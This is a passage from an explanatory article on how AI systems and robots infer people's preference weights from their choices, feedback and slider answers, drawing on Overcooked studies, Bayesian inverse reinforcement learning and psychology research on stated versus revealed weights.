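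Preferences may not have caused the improvement. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) showed that AIs fail with new partners in Overcooked largely because they encounter situations they never saw in training. For example, an AI that has only made onion soup has never seen a pot with two tomatoes in it. Training with partners that have odd preferences would fix this even if no human shared those preferences. The paper concluded that the original game is unsuitable for testing cooperation with strangers.

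Many researchers still build partners this way, usually with only a few possible weights. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) has nine behaviours in three groups of three. Each behaviour is either encouraged or discouraged, which gives eight combinations per group and 24 partners. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) builds 12 partners by setting the weights on two jobs in each group, such as plating food and washing plates, to −30 or +20 and fixing a third at +20. These weights represent people who strongly like or dislike a job, so a mild preference falls between two partners.

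Researchers now often use these partners to test AIs. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports that its AI scored best in most kitchens with 12 such partners it had not trained with, and cites earlier evidence that their variety more closely resembles that of human teams. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* also uses them only for evaluation.

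Other recent methods vary the training partners without drawing weights at random. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), one AI searches a model of plausible partners for those its teammate works worst with. Cooperation clearly improved in live tests with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the surroundings as well as the partners. Its AI outperformed earlier ones when paired with imitations of human players in the five original kitchens, which is consistent with unfamiliar situations being the main problem.

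### Preferences that a weighted sum leaves out

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward function would lead a person to play that way. The function in the proof can assign a separate reward to every action in every situation, while a weighted sum has only one number per event or objective, so the proof doesn't show that a weighted sum can describe everyone. A function flexible enough to fit any behaviour also can't be used to predict what a person will do in a situation where nobody has observed them.

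A single set of weights fails whenever a person's priorities depend on the situation. Suppose Dana's weight on health is 0.8 while she is unhurt but rises to 0.95 when she has 20 points of health left. Her threshold for deploying then falls from 25% to about 5%. A robot that uses a weight of 0.9 for the whole mission will have a threshold of 11%. It will wrongly predict that she deploys at a 20% threat when she is unhurt, and that she walks in at an 8% threat when she is close to death.

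In Overcooked, someone might be happy to plate a soup only if the other chef filled the pot. Designers can express this preference with a weight on "plating a soup that the partner cooked", but not with a weight on plating alone. Yu and colleagues' list already includes one conditional event, which counts picking up a dish as useful only if no dish is on the counter and there are more soups than dishes already taken. But designers have to think of each condition in advance. This requires knowledge of the game, which the researchers list as a limitation.

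Their proof also excludes people who adapt to their partner, as most people do. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that an AI should expect its partner's strategy to change over time. The Michigan model allows for changes in trust during the mission but keeps the player's weights fixed. If Dana became more careful after two injuries, the robot could easily mistake her new priorities for a loss of trust.

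## How can an AI infer a teammate's weights from their actions?

The behaviour model from the search mission predicts a player's choices from a known weight and a known level of trust. With a new player, the robot sees the choices and has to find the weight, so it runs the model in reverse. Bhat and colleagues do this with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. After each site, the robot revises its distribution of possible weights:

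new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(player's action if the weight is w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The products don't add up to 1, so the robot divides each by their total. It then estimates the player's weight as the mean of the new distribution.

### One update at one site

Suppose the robot considers only two possible weights, 0.5 and 0.9, and treats them as equally likely, so its estimate is their average, 0.70. The threat probability is 30%, an injury and a deployment each carry a penalty of 10, k is 1, and the player's trust is 0.6. The robot advises walking in.

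A player deciding alone at this site would deploy 2.9% of the time with a weight of 0.5 and 84.6% of the time with a weight of 0.9. The player decides alone only 40% of the time, so the chance of refusing the advice is 0.4 × 0.029 = 0.012 with the lower weight and 0.4 × 0.846 = 0.338 with the higher one. In all other cases the player accepts the advice.

| Player's response | Chance if w = 0.5 | Chance if w = 0.9 | Evidence | New probability of 0.9 | New estimate |
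|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and deploys | 0.012 | 0.338 | 29 to 1 for 0.9 | 97% | 0.89 |
| Accepts and walks in | 0.988 | 0.662 | 1.5 to 1 for 0.5 | 40% | 0.66 |

The results are similar if the robot considers every weight from 0 to 1 and starts with all of them equally likely. A refusal then raises its estimate from 0.50 to 0.85, while an acceptance lowers it only to 0.46.

Acceptance is weak evidence because the player may have wanted to walk in anyway or may simply have followed the robot's recommendation. A refusal can only come from the player's own judgement. The factor for ignoring the advice, 1 minus trust, is the same for every weight, so it cancels when the robot divides by the total. A refusal is therefore 29-to-1 evidence however much the player trusts the robot.

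As a result, if a player with a weight of 0.5 presses the wrong key and deploys, it takes nine acceptances at similar sites to cancel the effect.

Using the mean as the estimate can also produce poor predictions of behaviour, although it works well for choosing advice at a single site because expected reward is linear in w. In the starting position above, the robot should expect the player to deploy 44% of the time when deciding alone, which is the average of 3% and 85%. If the robot instead plugs the mean weight of 0.70 into the noisy-choice rule, it gets 29%.

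### When a trusting player agrees

If trust is 0.95 instead of 0.6, the chance of acceptance is 0.999 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.958 for a weight of 0.9. Acceptance is then only about 1.04 times as likely under the lower weight, so one acceptance moves the estimate from 0.700 to 0.696. It would take 81 acceptances to cancel one mistaken refusal, about twice the number of sites in a mission.

A robot with the wrong weight could therefore go uncorrected for a long time if the player trusts it. A player with a weight of 0.9 and a steady trust of 0.95 would refuse advice to walk into a 30% threat only 4% of the time, or fewer than twice in 40 sites. In practice, the player's trust would probably fall and refusals would become more common, but the robot would learn the weight only after its bad advice had caused a few injuries.

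An easy improvement would be to have players choose before they see the advice, then let them change their minds. The first choice doesn't depend on trust. At this site, it gives an information gain (the reduction in uncertainty used earlier to pick questions) of 0.58 bits, while a response to the advice gives 0.16 bits at a trust of 0.6 and 0.02 bits at a trust of 0.95. However, players would have to press an extra key at every site, and once they have committed to a choice, they might be less willing to take good advice.

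The number of observations matters because people tire of providing them. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) notes that learning rewards this way can place a large burden on users. It proposes modelling how a robot's behaviour affects the person, so that the algorithm can predict which trials will reduce its uncertainty most.

### Different players, same choices

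More observations don't always help, because two players with different weights can behave identically in the situations the robot has seen. The table gives three examples, all based on sites with a 30% threat. For each example, the last column describes a change that would reveal the difference in weights.

| Observed at 30% sites | One explanation | Another explanation | Deployments after a change |
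|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses advice to walk in 34% of the time | Weight 0.9, trust 0.6 | Weight 0.72, trust 0 | Robot advises deploying: 94% or 34% |
| Deploys 85% of the time when deciding alone | Weight 0.9, k = 1 | Weight 0.83, k = 2 | Threat falls to 10%: 48% or 16% |
| Deploys 85% of the time when deciding alone | Weight 0.9, believes the scan | Weight 0.8, treats 30% as 46% | Deployment takes twice as long: 67% or 43% |

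To separate weight from trust, the robot needs to give both kinds of advice at similar sites. A robot that always gives what it considers the best advice will rarely give both. The Michigan robot instead estimates trust from the ratings that players give after every site. This works as long as a rating of 60 means that the player follows the advice blindly 60% of the time, but there is little reason to assume that. Suppose Dana, whose weight is 0.8, rates her trust at 70 but behaves as if it were 60. The robot would estimate her weight at about 0.88 from how often she refuses advice to walk into sites with a 30% threat. It would then advise deploying above a threat of 14%, although her own threshold is 25%.

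The rationality coefficient, k, is easier to separate from the weight because threat levels vary from site to site. But the method still has to assume that k is the same at every site, and people choose less consistently when a trade-off is hard. For players who care little about health, the estimate depends almost entirely on how the model treats mistakes. The robot could not tell a weight of 0.1 from 0.4 if players were perfectly consistent, but with k = 1 it can. At a 90% threat, a player with a weight of 0.4 deploys 8% of the time and one with a weight of 0.1 almost never does. The robot is then inferring priorities from how often players make errors, so its estimate will be wrong if real errors don't follow the noisy-choice rule.

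Mistaken beliefs are the hardest to deal with. Suppose the second player in the last row consistently exaggerates the scan, treating a 10% threat as 24%, a 30% threat as 46% and a 60% threat as 80%. If the exaggeration follows this linear pattern, then at every site with a threat of up to 77%, the model predicts the same choices as for a player with a weight of 0.9 who believes the scan, so no number of such sites would separate them. But the robot should treat them differently. It should respect the caution of the player who believes the scan, whereas the player who exaggerates it might prefer to hear that it is accurate.

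In the Michigan missions, beliefs also differ by design, because Bhat and Shi gave the robot prior information about threats that players didn't have. Suppose the scan shows a 30% chance of a threat, the robot's prior information raises its estimate to 60%, and the player refuses advice to deploy. The refusal favours a weight of 0.5 over 0.9 by 6 to 1 if the robot uses the 30% the player saw. If the robot used its own 60%, the ratio would be 73 to 1, and it would wrongly conclude that the player cared little about injury when the player only lacked its information.

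Economists have long estimated people's goals from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews results showing that behaviour alone can't identify both preferences and beliefs without further assumptions. One solution is to study people whose goal is obvious. Tennis players want to win, so researchers could use their serves to estimate how likely they thought each serve direction was to succeed. The review also suggests experiments that change the environment and record how people respond, as the longer deployment does in the table. That test assumes that the delay doesn't change how people read the scan.

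*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result for choices between two options. People may pay little attention to the difference in value, or may lean towards a default option regardless of its value. Any rewards an analyst assumes will fit the choices perfectly under some set of defaults. Following the robot's advice without thinking is one such default, so a robot that knew nothing about a player's trust could not tell from the choices alone which rewards were right.

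Altruism adds another ambiguity. According to *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), even an observer who knows how altruistic each person is can't fully separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others without seeing them in several different groups. A team that always has the same members would not provide that variety.

Inference can still work. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which studies choices that affect other people's payoffs, concludes that an observer can recover the values behind a choice in fine detail, with a realistic measure of uncertainty. But the assumptions can affect the answer even when the data are the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) ran two algorithms on the actions of 52 people in a pedestrian task and 47 in a highway task. The two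 algorithms' inferred rewards for the same person had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the first task and 0.86 in the second. The lowest correlation for any one person was 0.54. In the pedestrian task, the inferred rewards also matched people's preferences between two of the actions only moderately well, with a typical rank correlation of about 0.6.

### Starting from a slider answer

The robot needs a prior, the distribution over weights it assumes before it has seen the player act. The simplest prior treats all weights as equally likely. In 2023 Bhat and colleagues suggested basing the prior on data instead, and Bhat and Shi later did so for one of their experiments. They ran the learning algorithm on an earlier group of players, starting each from a uniform prior, and built an average distribution from the results. This gives the robot some information about typical players from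 the start, but it also carries over any mistakes in the model. If the earlier players overestimated threats, the algorithm would have recorded this as concern for health, and the robot would start with too high a health weight for every new player.

Each player's slider answer could set their prior, although Bhat and Shi didn't use it that way. Designers would first need to know how players with a given answer tend to behave. Suppose that, among earlier players who put the marker near 0.9, four behaved as if their weight was 0.9 for every one who behaved as if it was 0.5. A new player with that answer would start with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of 0.9. The update multiplies these odds by how many times as likely the player's action is under a weight of 0.9 as under 0.5. The odds become about 115 to 1 after a refusal and 2.7 to 1 after an acceptance.

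The next table uses the same site, a trust of 0.6, and the assumption that an answer near 0.5 is equally informative in the other direction.

| Slider answer | Starting estimate | After one acceptance | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| None | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Near 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

The slider answer is most useful for players who accept nearly all advice, because their actions reveal little about their weights. Once a player has refused advice to walk in, their slider answer hardly matters.

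The robot should never treat the answer as certain. If it gave a weight of 0.8 a probability of 1, every other weight would have a probability of 0, and no amount of evidence could raise it. Designers also have to convert the answer to the right units. Otherwise, if Dana answers 0.44 for full health against the whole mission time, the robot will start from a weight at which deploying is never worthwhile.

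A prior can't resolve the ambiguities in the previous table either. When two explanations predict the same choices, the evidence from every site is 1 to 1, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* argues more generally that neither a Bayesian prior, a larger model nor more passive observation will recover the reward by itself. A slider answer can still help because it is a different kind of observation. A player who overestimates threats but cares only moderately about health might well put the marker at 0.8, which would give the robot some reason to doubt that her caution comes from a weight of 0.9.

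### Robot scouts that propose and explain

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes three robot scouts that learn, all at once, the weights a human commander gives to four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. The weights add up to 1, and only the commander knows them. The commander guides the scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects each proposal.

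The scouts start with a weight of 0.25 on every goal. They assume the commander is more likely to accept a route if it improves the team's plan under the true weights, and after each round they shift their estimate in the direction that makes the feedback more probable. They then adjust the estimate again, assuming the commander is trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, and a helpful commander would pick the one that brings the scouts' estimate closest to the true weights, so the scouts also learn from the combinations the commander didn't pick.

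The scouts always proposed the plan they currently considered best, rather than the one they would learn most from. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that the scouts are least sure about the most informative proposals, and that a commander who kept seeing such proposals would find the scouts unreliable.

The researchers analysed 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals. Another also saw a one-sentence reason for each, for example that the route was among the fastest. The third saw the proposals, the reasons, the costs and the scouts' changing estimates. At the end of the game, the rank correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true weights was 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was not reliable.

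The four goals form six pairs, and this correlation is the share of pairs the scouts ordered correctly minus the share they ordered incorrectly. Ignoring ties, the scouts ordered about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They reached roughly this level a quarter of the way through the game, after about four rounds and a dozen answers, and improved little after that. Explanations seem to have made each answer more informative, presumably because commanders knew what they were approving.

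Even the correct order doesn't give the AI a usable weight, as with Dana's ranking of health above time. The figures may also look better than they should, because the researchers removed 13 participants as statistical outliers, seven of them from the group with full explanations. The researchers also assigned each commander one of seven sets of weights, which stayed on the screen during the game, so the commanders weren't expressing their own priorities. This gave the scouts a known right answer, but a person with a vague or changing sense of what matters would be harder to read.

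### Learning from work and from buttons

In the scout game, the commander only gives feedback. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied people who also did half of the work. A robot arm passes ingredients to a person, who assembles a pizza. The researchers use eight weights to describe what people may care about, such as the order of the ingredients or how many containers are on the table at once.

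Their method, PIE, combines evidence from the person's actions and from their feedback on the robot's actions. The robot treats each of the person's actions as a choice over everything else they could have done at that moment, and applies the noisy-choice rule. The person can also press one of two buttons to approve or disapprove of what the robot just did. Approval counts as a choice of the robot's action over its alternatives, and disapproval as a choice of the alternatives. The robot then looks for the weights that make all these choices most probable. Each source of evidence can have its own rationality coefficient, since someone might assemble pizzas carefully but press buttons carelessly.

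In simulations with ten pizzas each, combining actions and buttons gave an average distance of 0.15 between the estimated and true weights, compared with 0.24 for actions alone and 0.25 for buttons alone. Wrong assumptions about rationality made the estimates worse, most of all when the robot was wrong about both sources. A robot that learned only from the buttons, for example, had an error of 0.44 when it assumed the presses were close to random, although the simulated people pressed the buttons perfectly after every step.

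Candon and colleagues then collected data from 21 people, who each made a practice pizza and then three more. The researchers used the practice pizza to estimate how rational each person's actions and button presses were, and later ran the learning on the recordings.

| Evidence used | Error in weights, simulation | Error in weights, real people | Robot actions that conflict with the preferences, real people |
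|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and buttons | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36% |
| Actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33% |
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 47% |

The errors were much larger with real people, although three pizzas also provide less evidence than ten. The methods ranked in the same order as in the simulation, but the overall difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. Actions alone did slightly better than the combination on the more practical measure of how often a robot using the learned weights would act against the person's preferences. A cautious reading is that people's own work was at least as informative as their button presses, and it required no extra effort. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) also have a robot learn weights without asking questions, but they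 tested it only with simulated users.

PIE can learn about the robot's job from the person's work because it assumes that the same weights apply to both. This assumption is reasonable for the order of ingredients, since someone who puts the cheese on before the sauce will also want the robot to pass the cheese first. It would fail for preferences about who does what. A cook in Overcooked who always delivers the soup may want the AI to stay away from the dishes, but an AI using PIE would conclude that it should deliver soup too.

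## Do the weights people state match the weights their choices reveal?

If players' slider answers usually matched the weights inferred from their choices, designers could ask one question and skip most of the inference. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people know their own weights well enough for this to work.

### The sceptical case

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people look for a plausible cause, much as they would to explain a stranger's choice, and their answer is right if that cause happens to be the real one.

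In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read the file of a candidate for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the candidate on four qualities, then reported how each fact had affected each rating. Other participants, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings.

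| Rating | Correlation between readers' reports and actual effects | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows which facts ought to count, and the outsiders were just as accurate about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

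These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each rests on just five facts, so one unusual effect could change it a lot. The researchers also compared average reports with average effects. Because each woman read only one version of the file, they could not tell how the spilled coffee had affected any one woman's rating, or whether her report of that effect was accurate. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

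Even on the sceptical account, a slider should be partly accurate. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the real influences on their choices are plausible and easy to notice, as health and time are. They expected people to miss influences such as the order in which things appear. A player might deploy the armoured robot more readily just after an injury, whatever the scan shows, without realising it. Nisbett and Wilson would also expect a stranger to set the slider about as accurately as the player could.

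### Weights recovered from judgements

Other researchers estimated each person's weights separately. They had the person judge many cases, used regression to find how much each piece of information affected the judgements, and compared the results with the weights the person reported. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) and Reilly and Doherty (1992) as evidence that the two sets of weights match only partly, and that the match depends on how researchers measure it.

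Part of the mismatch arises because a weighted sum doesn't describe how everyone judges. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared predictions from people's stated weights with predictions from a regression on their judgements. The two agreed closely for people whose stated policies were essentially linear, meaning the importance of one piece of information didn't depend on the others.

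*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) puts the usual correlation between weights from different methods at 0.40 to 0.70, which means that one set of weights accounts for 16% to 49% of the variation in the other.

Their own four experiments on school choice gave similar results. Participants imagined choosing a high school for their child and made 14 choices, each between three schools described by attributes such as graduation rate and test results. Most participants saw seven attributes. They then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each one. The researchers estimated how much each participant valued every level of every attribute, and calculated

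revealed weight = (value of best level − value of worst level)/(sum of these differences over all attributes)

This is a kind of swing weight, because it depends on the range of schools that participants saw. For each attribute, the researchers then correlated stated and revealed weights across participants. The correlations averaged 0.45 to 0.54, depending on the experiment. When participants instead rated importance from 1 to 9, the average was 0.34 to 0.40, although the difference between the two formats was never statistically clear. Correlations were no higher for parents of teenagers than for a general sample.

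Even people with perfect self-knowledge wouldn't have reached a correlation of 1, because 14 choices are too few to estimate seven weights exactly. Cash and Oppenheimer therefore simulated participants who chose according to the real participants' stated weights. The simulated participants reached average correlations of 0.69 to 0.79, well above those of the real participants. But they always picked the school with the highest score, and real people choose less consistently. The highest correlation real participants could reach is therefore probably lower, and some of the gap may be due to noise rather than poor self-knowledge.

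The share of choices that would change may be more useful in practice than a correlation. Stated and revealed weights implied different schools in 16% to 21% of the choices.

In the last experiment, some participants also saw an overall grade for each school from a made-up rating website. Their choices implied an average weight of 12% to 17% for the grade, but they reported only 6% to 12%. Some of this gap could be an artefact, because revealed weights can't be negative, so noise inflates small ones. If the gap is real, players might also rely on a robot's recommendations more than they report.

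### A hundred choices between homes or films

The strongest evidence that people know their weights comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table of nine attributes. Two groups chose between homes to rent, and a third chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer of one they had picked. All participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

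The researchers tested whether participants added up all nine weighted attributes or took shortcuts. They considered three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all, and noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Some of these can be combined, which made six possible methods including the full weighted sum. Only about 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they probably misjudged how well people understood their own choices.

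For each participant, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine weights that best fitted the choices.

| | Homes, first group | Homes, second group | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation within a person | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Only each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
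| Reported the right method (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, and they could score close to 1 just by naming it. The second and third rows of correlations show that the result doesn't depend on these participants, or on people knowing which attributes they ignored. Some of the accuracy was probably still easy to achieve, because the weights could be negative and people got some credit for knowing that heavy traffic counts against a home.

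Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each of 421 observers all 100 choices by one participant and paid them more the better they identified that person's weights and method. The observers' correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants' own. People therefore seem to know something about their own weights that a motivated stranger can't work out from their choices. They might know it from remembering earlier choices rather than from introspection, but participants with more experience of renting homes or picking films were no more accurate.

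These results surprised decision scientists. When the researchers described the home studies to 147 of them, the average prediction was a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80. The same scientists predicted almost exactly how many participants would report the right method.

Players' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured explained the variation. Questionnaires about introspection didn't explain it either, so a robot can't tell whose slider answers to trust by asking players how well they know themselves.

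The study's conditions favored self-knowledge. The researchers showed people every attribute in a table and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing. People reported their weights after making their choices, whereas players set the Michigan slider before a mission. Morris and colleagues point out that their results don't cover the weights people expect to use in future. By the second or third mission, though, a player can at least remember the earlier ones.

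### Stated priorities and ratings of AI responses

Chen and colleagues studied a much messier task using PRISM, a public dataset in which people first rated how important it was that an AI's responses be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held a median of six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four AI models answered the same opening message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 1,396 people, 29,347 answers and 21 models, all from late 2023.

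The researchers asked whether people who called an attribute important also rewarded it more:

person's weight on an attribute = average weight + γ × person's stated importance

If γ is zero, the survey answers don't help predict the ratings. The estimate of γ depended on how the researchers measured attributes such as factuality. The table gives the average γ in rating points, first with each measure on its own and then with all three in one model.

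| How the researchers measured the attribute | Separately | Together |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| The mix of text features that best predicted people's perceptions | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| How strong other participants found that AI model on the attribute | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The zero probably reflects poor measures more than poor self-knowledge. The density of numbers and names in an answer was almost unrelated to how factual participants found it. Stated priorities did predict ratings when the measure was other people's perceptions. Pairing people's priorities with the wrong attributes removed the effect, so the match was specific to each attribute. But the researchers added this comparison after writing their analysis plan, and the perceptions describe each AI model as a whole, not the particular answers people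 rated.

Even the best figure is small compared with the effects of features the survey never mentioned. An answer one standard deviation longer than others in the same conversation got about 5.6 more rating points. People's priorities across the surveyed attributes didn't predict how much weight they gave length, but those whose comments in earlier conversations had asked for shorter answers gave it less weight in later ones.

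Information about individuals did little to help predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time. Adding stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and the most useful personal information, such as the person's written comments, added 0.13 percentage points. A better model that still treated everyone alike added 1.11 points.

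People differed considerably in how much they cared about length. In the units Chen and colleagues used, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. Someone one standard deviation above the average cares more than six times as much about length as someone one standard deviation below it. But six conversations per person were too few to estimate each individual's weights reliably. Weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02 with weights from the other half, and simulations showed that correlations this low are normal with so little data, even when people differ.

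### Why the results differ

| | School choice | Homes and films | AI responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Tables of labelled attributes | Tables of labelled attributes | Ordinary text |
| Data per person | 14 choices | 100 choices | About 6 conversations |
| When people stated their weights | Afterwards | Afterwards | Beforehand |
| What the researchers compared | Different people on one attribute | Different attributes for one person | Different people on one attribute |

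The task explains part of the difference. Someone who cares about kitchens can read the kitchen's rating in the table, but someone who cares about factuality has to judge for herself whether a paragraph is factual. The search mission is more like the tables, since the screen shows the threat probability and the search time with and without the armoured robot.

How concretely the attributes are described also matters. In the home studies, people reported on the same attributes that appeared in their choices. In the PRISM survey, answers about broad qualities gave little information about a concrete feature like length, while concrete requests about length were informative. A slider between "saving health" and "saving time" is fairly abstract. Naming an injury and a 15-second delay would bring the question closer to the decision, though it may not fix the problem completely because people tend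 to ignore ranges.

The amount of data can't fully explain the differences in correlation. Participants made 100 choices about films, as others did about homes, but the correlation for films was only 0.57. People may find it harder to report how they choose films because far fewer of them relied on a single attribute. The school study also used tables and had people state their weights after choosing, but its correlations were still well below those for homes. It had less data per person and measured a different kind of accuracy.

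### Knowing your own order and differing from others

Morris and colleagues measured whether people can tell which attributes matter more to them than others. Cash and Oppenheimer measured whether people who report a high weight on an attribute really give it more weight than other people do. Someone could easily do well on the first measure and badly on the second. For example, she may know that she cares far more about rent than about the kitchen, but not whether she cares more about rent than her neighbour does.

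The first kind of accuracy is almost meaningless for a slider with two objectives. The two weights add up to 1, so the correlation between a player's stated and revealed weights is always 1 or −1, or undefined if either pair is split equally. A player who answers 0.55 but behaves as if her weight were 0.95 gets a correlation of 1. Yet her answer implies that she deploys when the probability of a threat is above 82%, and she actually deploys when it is above 5%.

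The next table shows four invented players and the deployment thresholds that follow from their weights when an injury and a deployment each carry a penalty of 10.

| Player | Slider answer | Weight revealed by choices | Threshold from the slider | Threshold from choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 67% | 25% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 43% | 67% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 25% | 11% |
| D | 0.9 | 0.7 | 11% | 43% |

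All four players correctly report that health matters more to them than time, and their average slider answer equals their average revealed weight. But the correlation between slider answers and revealed weights across players is exactly zero, so a robot would do better to ignore the slider and give everyone a weight of 0.75.

A consistent error would be much easier to correct. If every player's answer were 0.1 too high, the correlation across players would be 1, and the robot could subtract 0.1 once its designers noticed the error.

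Morris and colleagues' study provides indirect evidence that people know something about how they differ from others. Observers knew roughly what people look for in a home and saw every choice, but participants still described themselves better than the observers did. A correlation of zero is therefore unlikely for a slider, though the study doesn't show how high the correlation would be. Both research teams have published their data, so someone could calculate both kinds of accuracy for the same people.

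The school-choice results give a rough idea of what a slider might be worth. Suppose players' revealed weights average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A robot that gives everyone the average has a typical error of 0.15. If slider answers have a correlation of r with revealed weights across players, using them reduces the error to

0.15 × √(1 − r²)

The error is 0.13 with r = 0.5 and would be 0.09 with r = 0.8. Seeing one choice that a player makes without advice at a site with a 25% threat would reduce the error to about 0.12, assuming k is 1 and costs are 10. The robot would therefore learn less from a slider as accurate as the school-choice reports than from a single well-placed decision. The slider's main advantage would be that the robot has the answer before the first site.

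### A test in the search mission

Bhat and colleagues had the data for a first comparison in 2023, since their 12 players both set the slider and made choices. But they reported only trust and how often players agreed with the robot, and didn't compare slider answers with inferred weights. Twelve people would have been too few anyway, because a correlation of 0.5 in a sample that size has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.83. The inferred weights would also depend on the robot's model of trust.

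A proper test would need around 200 players, which would narrow that interval to between 0.39 and 0.60. They would first play a few practice sites to learn what an injury and a delay meant in the game. Half would then get the usual slider, and half would get one that compares one injury with one 15-second deployment. Everyone would answer before the mission, when a robot needs the information, and again afterwards, as in Morris and colleagues' study.

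Players would make a first choice at each of 40 sites before seeing any advice. Threat probabilities should be spread evenly across the sites, from 0 to 100%. If k is about 1, the 40 first choices would estimate a weight of 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.04, so estimating one trade-off takes far less data than estimating nine. For a player with a weight of 0.3, who almost never deploys, the error would be about 0.12. Cutting the deployment time from 15 seconds to 3 at some sites would help, because this player would tend to deploy there when the threat probability is above 47%. Players should also estimate the threat themselves at a few sites, in case they exaggerate what the scan reports.

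Analysts should first report the correlation across players between stated and revealed weights, and whether slider answers tend to be too high or too low. They should then predict each player's choices at the last 20 sites in three ways: from the other players' average weight, from the player's slider answer, and from the player's first 20 choices. Observers could watch those first 20 choices and fill in the slider on the player's behalf. If the observers' answers predicted the remaining choices as well as the player's own answer did, a robot would have little reason to ask players for their weights.

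The team part of the test comes after the first choice, when the robot gives advice and players can change their minds. If slider answers match the first choices well and the final choices poorly, players know their own weights but are following the robot. The robot should sometimes advise against a player's first choice, because if it always agrees with her, we can't tell whether she is following it.

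A mismatch still wouldn't show which weight is wrong. Dana might set the slider to 0.8 but use a simple rule during the mission, deploying whenever a threat is more likely than not. Her choices would then reveal a weight of 0.67. A robot predicting her choices should use 0.67, but if she adopted the rule only to save effort, 0.8 would be the better weight for advising her. The researchers could find out by showing her both thresholds, 25% and 50%, after the mission and asking which she would want the robot to use.

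## How reliable is one slider answer?

A player's slider answer may also disagree with her choices because the answer is noisy. Suppose Dana, whose weight on health is 0.8, puts the marker at 70 before a mission. If she could forget her answer and respond again a minute later, she might put it at 85.

Researchers usually treat an answer as a true value plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation between people that comes from their true values:

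reliability = variance of true values/(variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the slider has a reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variance in players' answers comes from real differences in how they weigh health against time.

### Estimating the error

When a questionnaire has several questions about the same thing, researchers can estimate reliability from one sitting by checking how well the answers agree. This is called internal consistency, and its usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. With m questions,

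alpha = m/(m − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances/variance of the total score)

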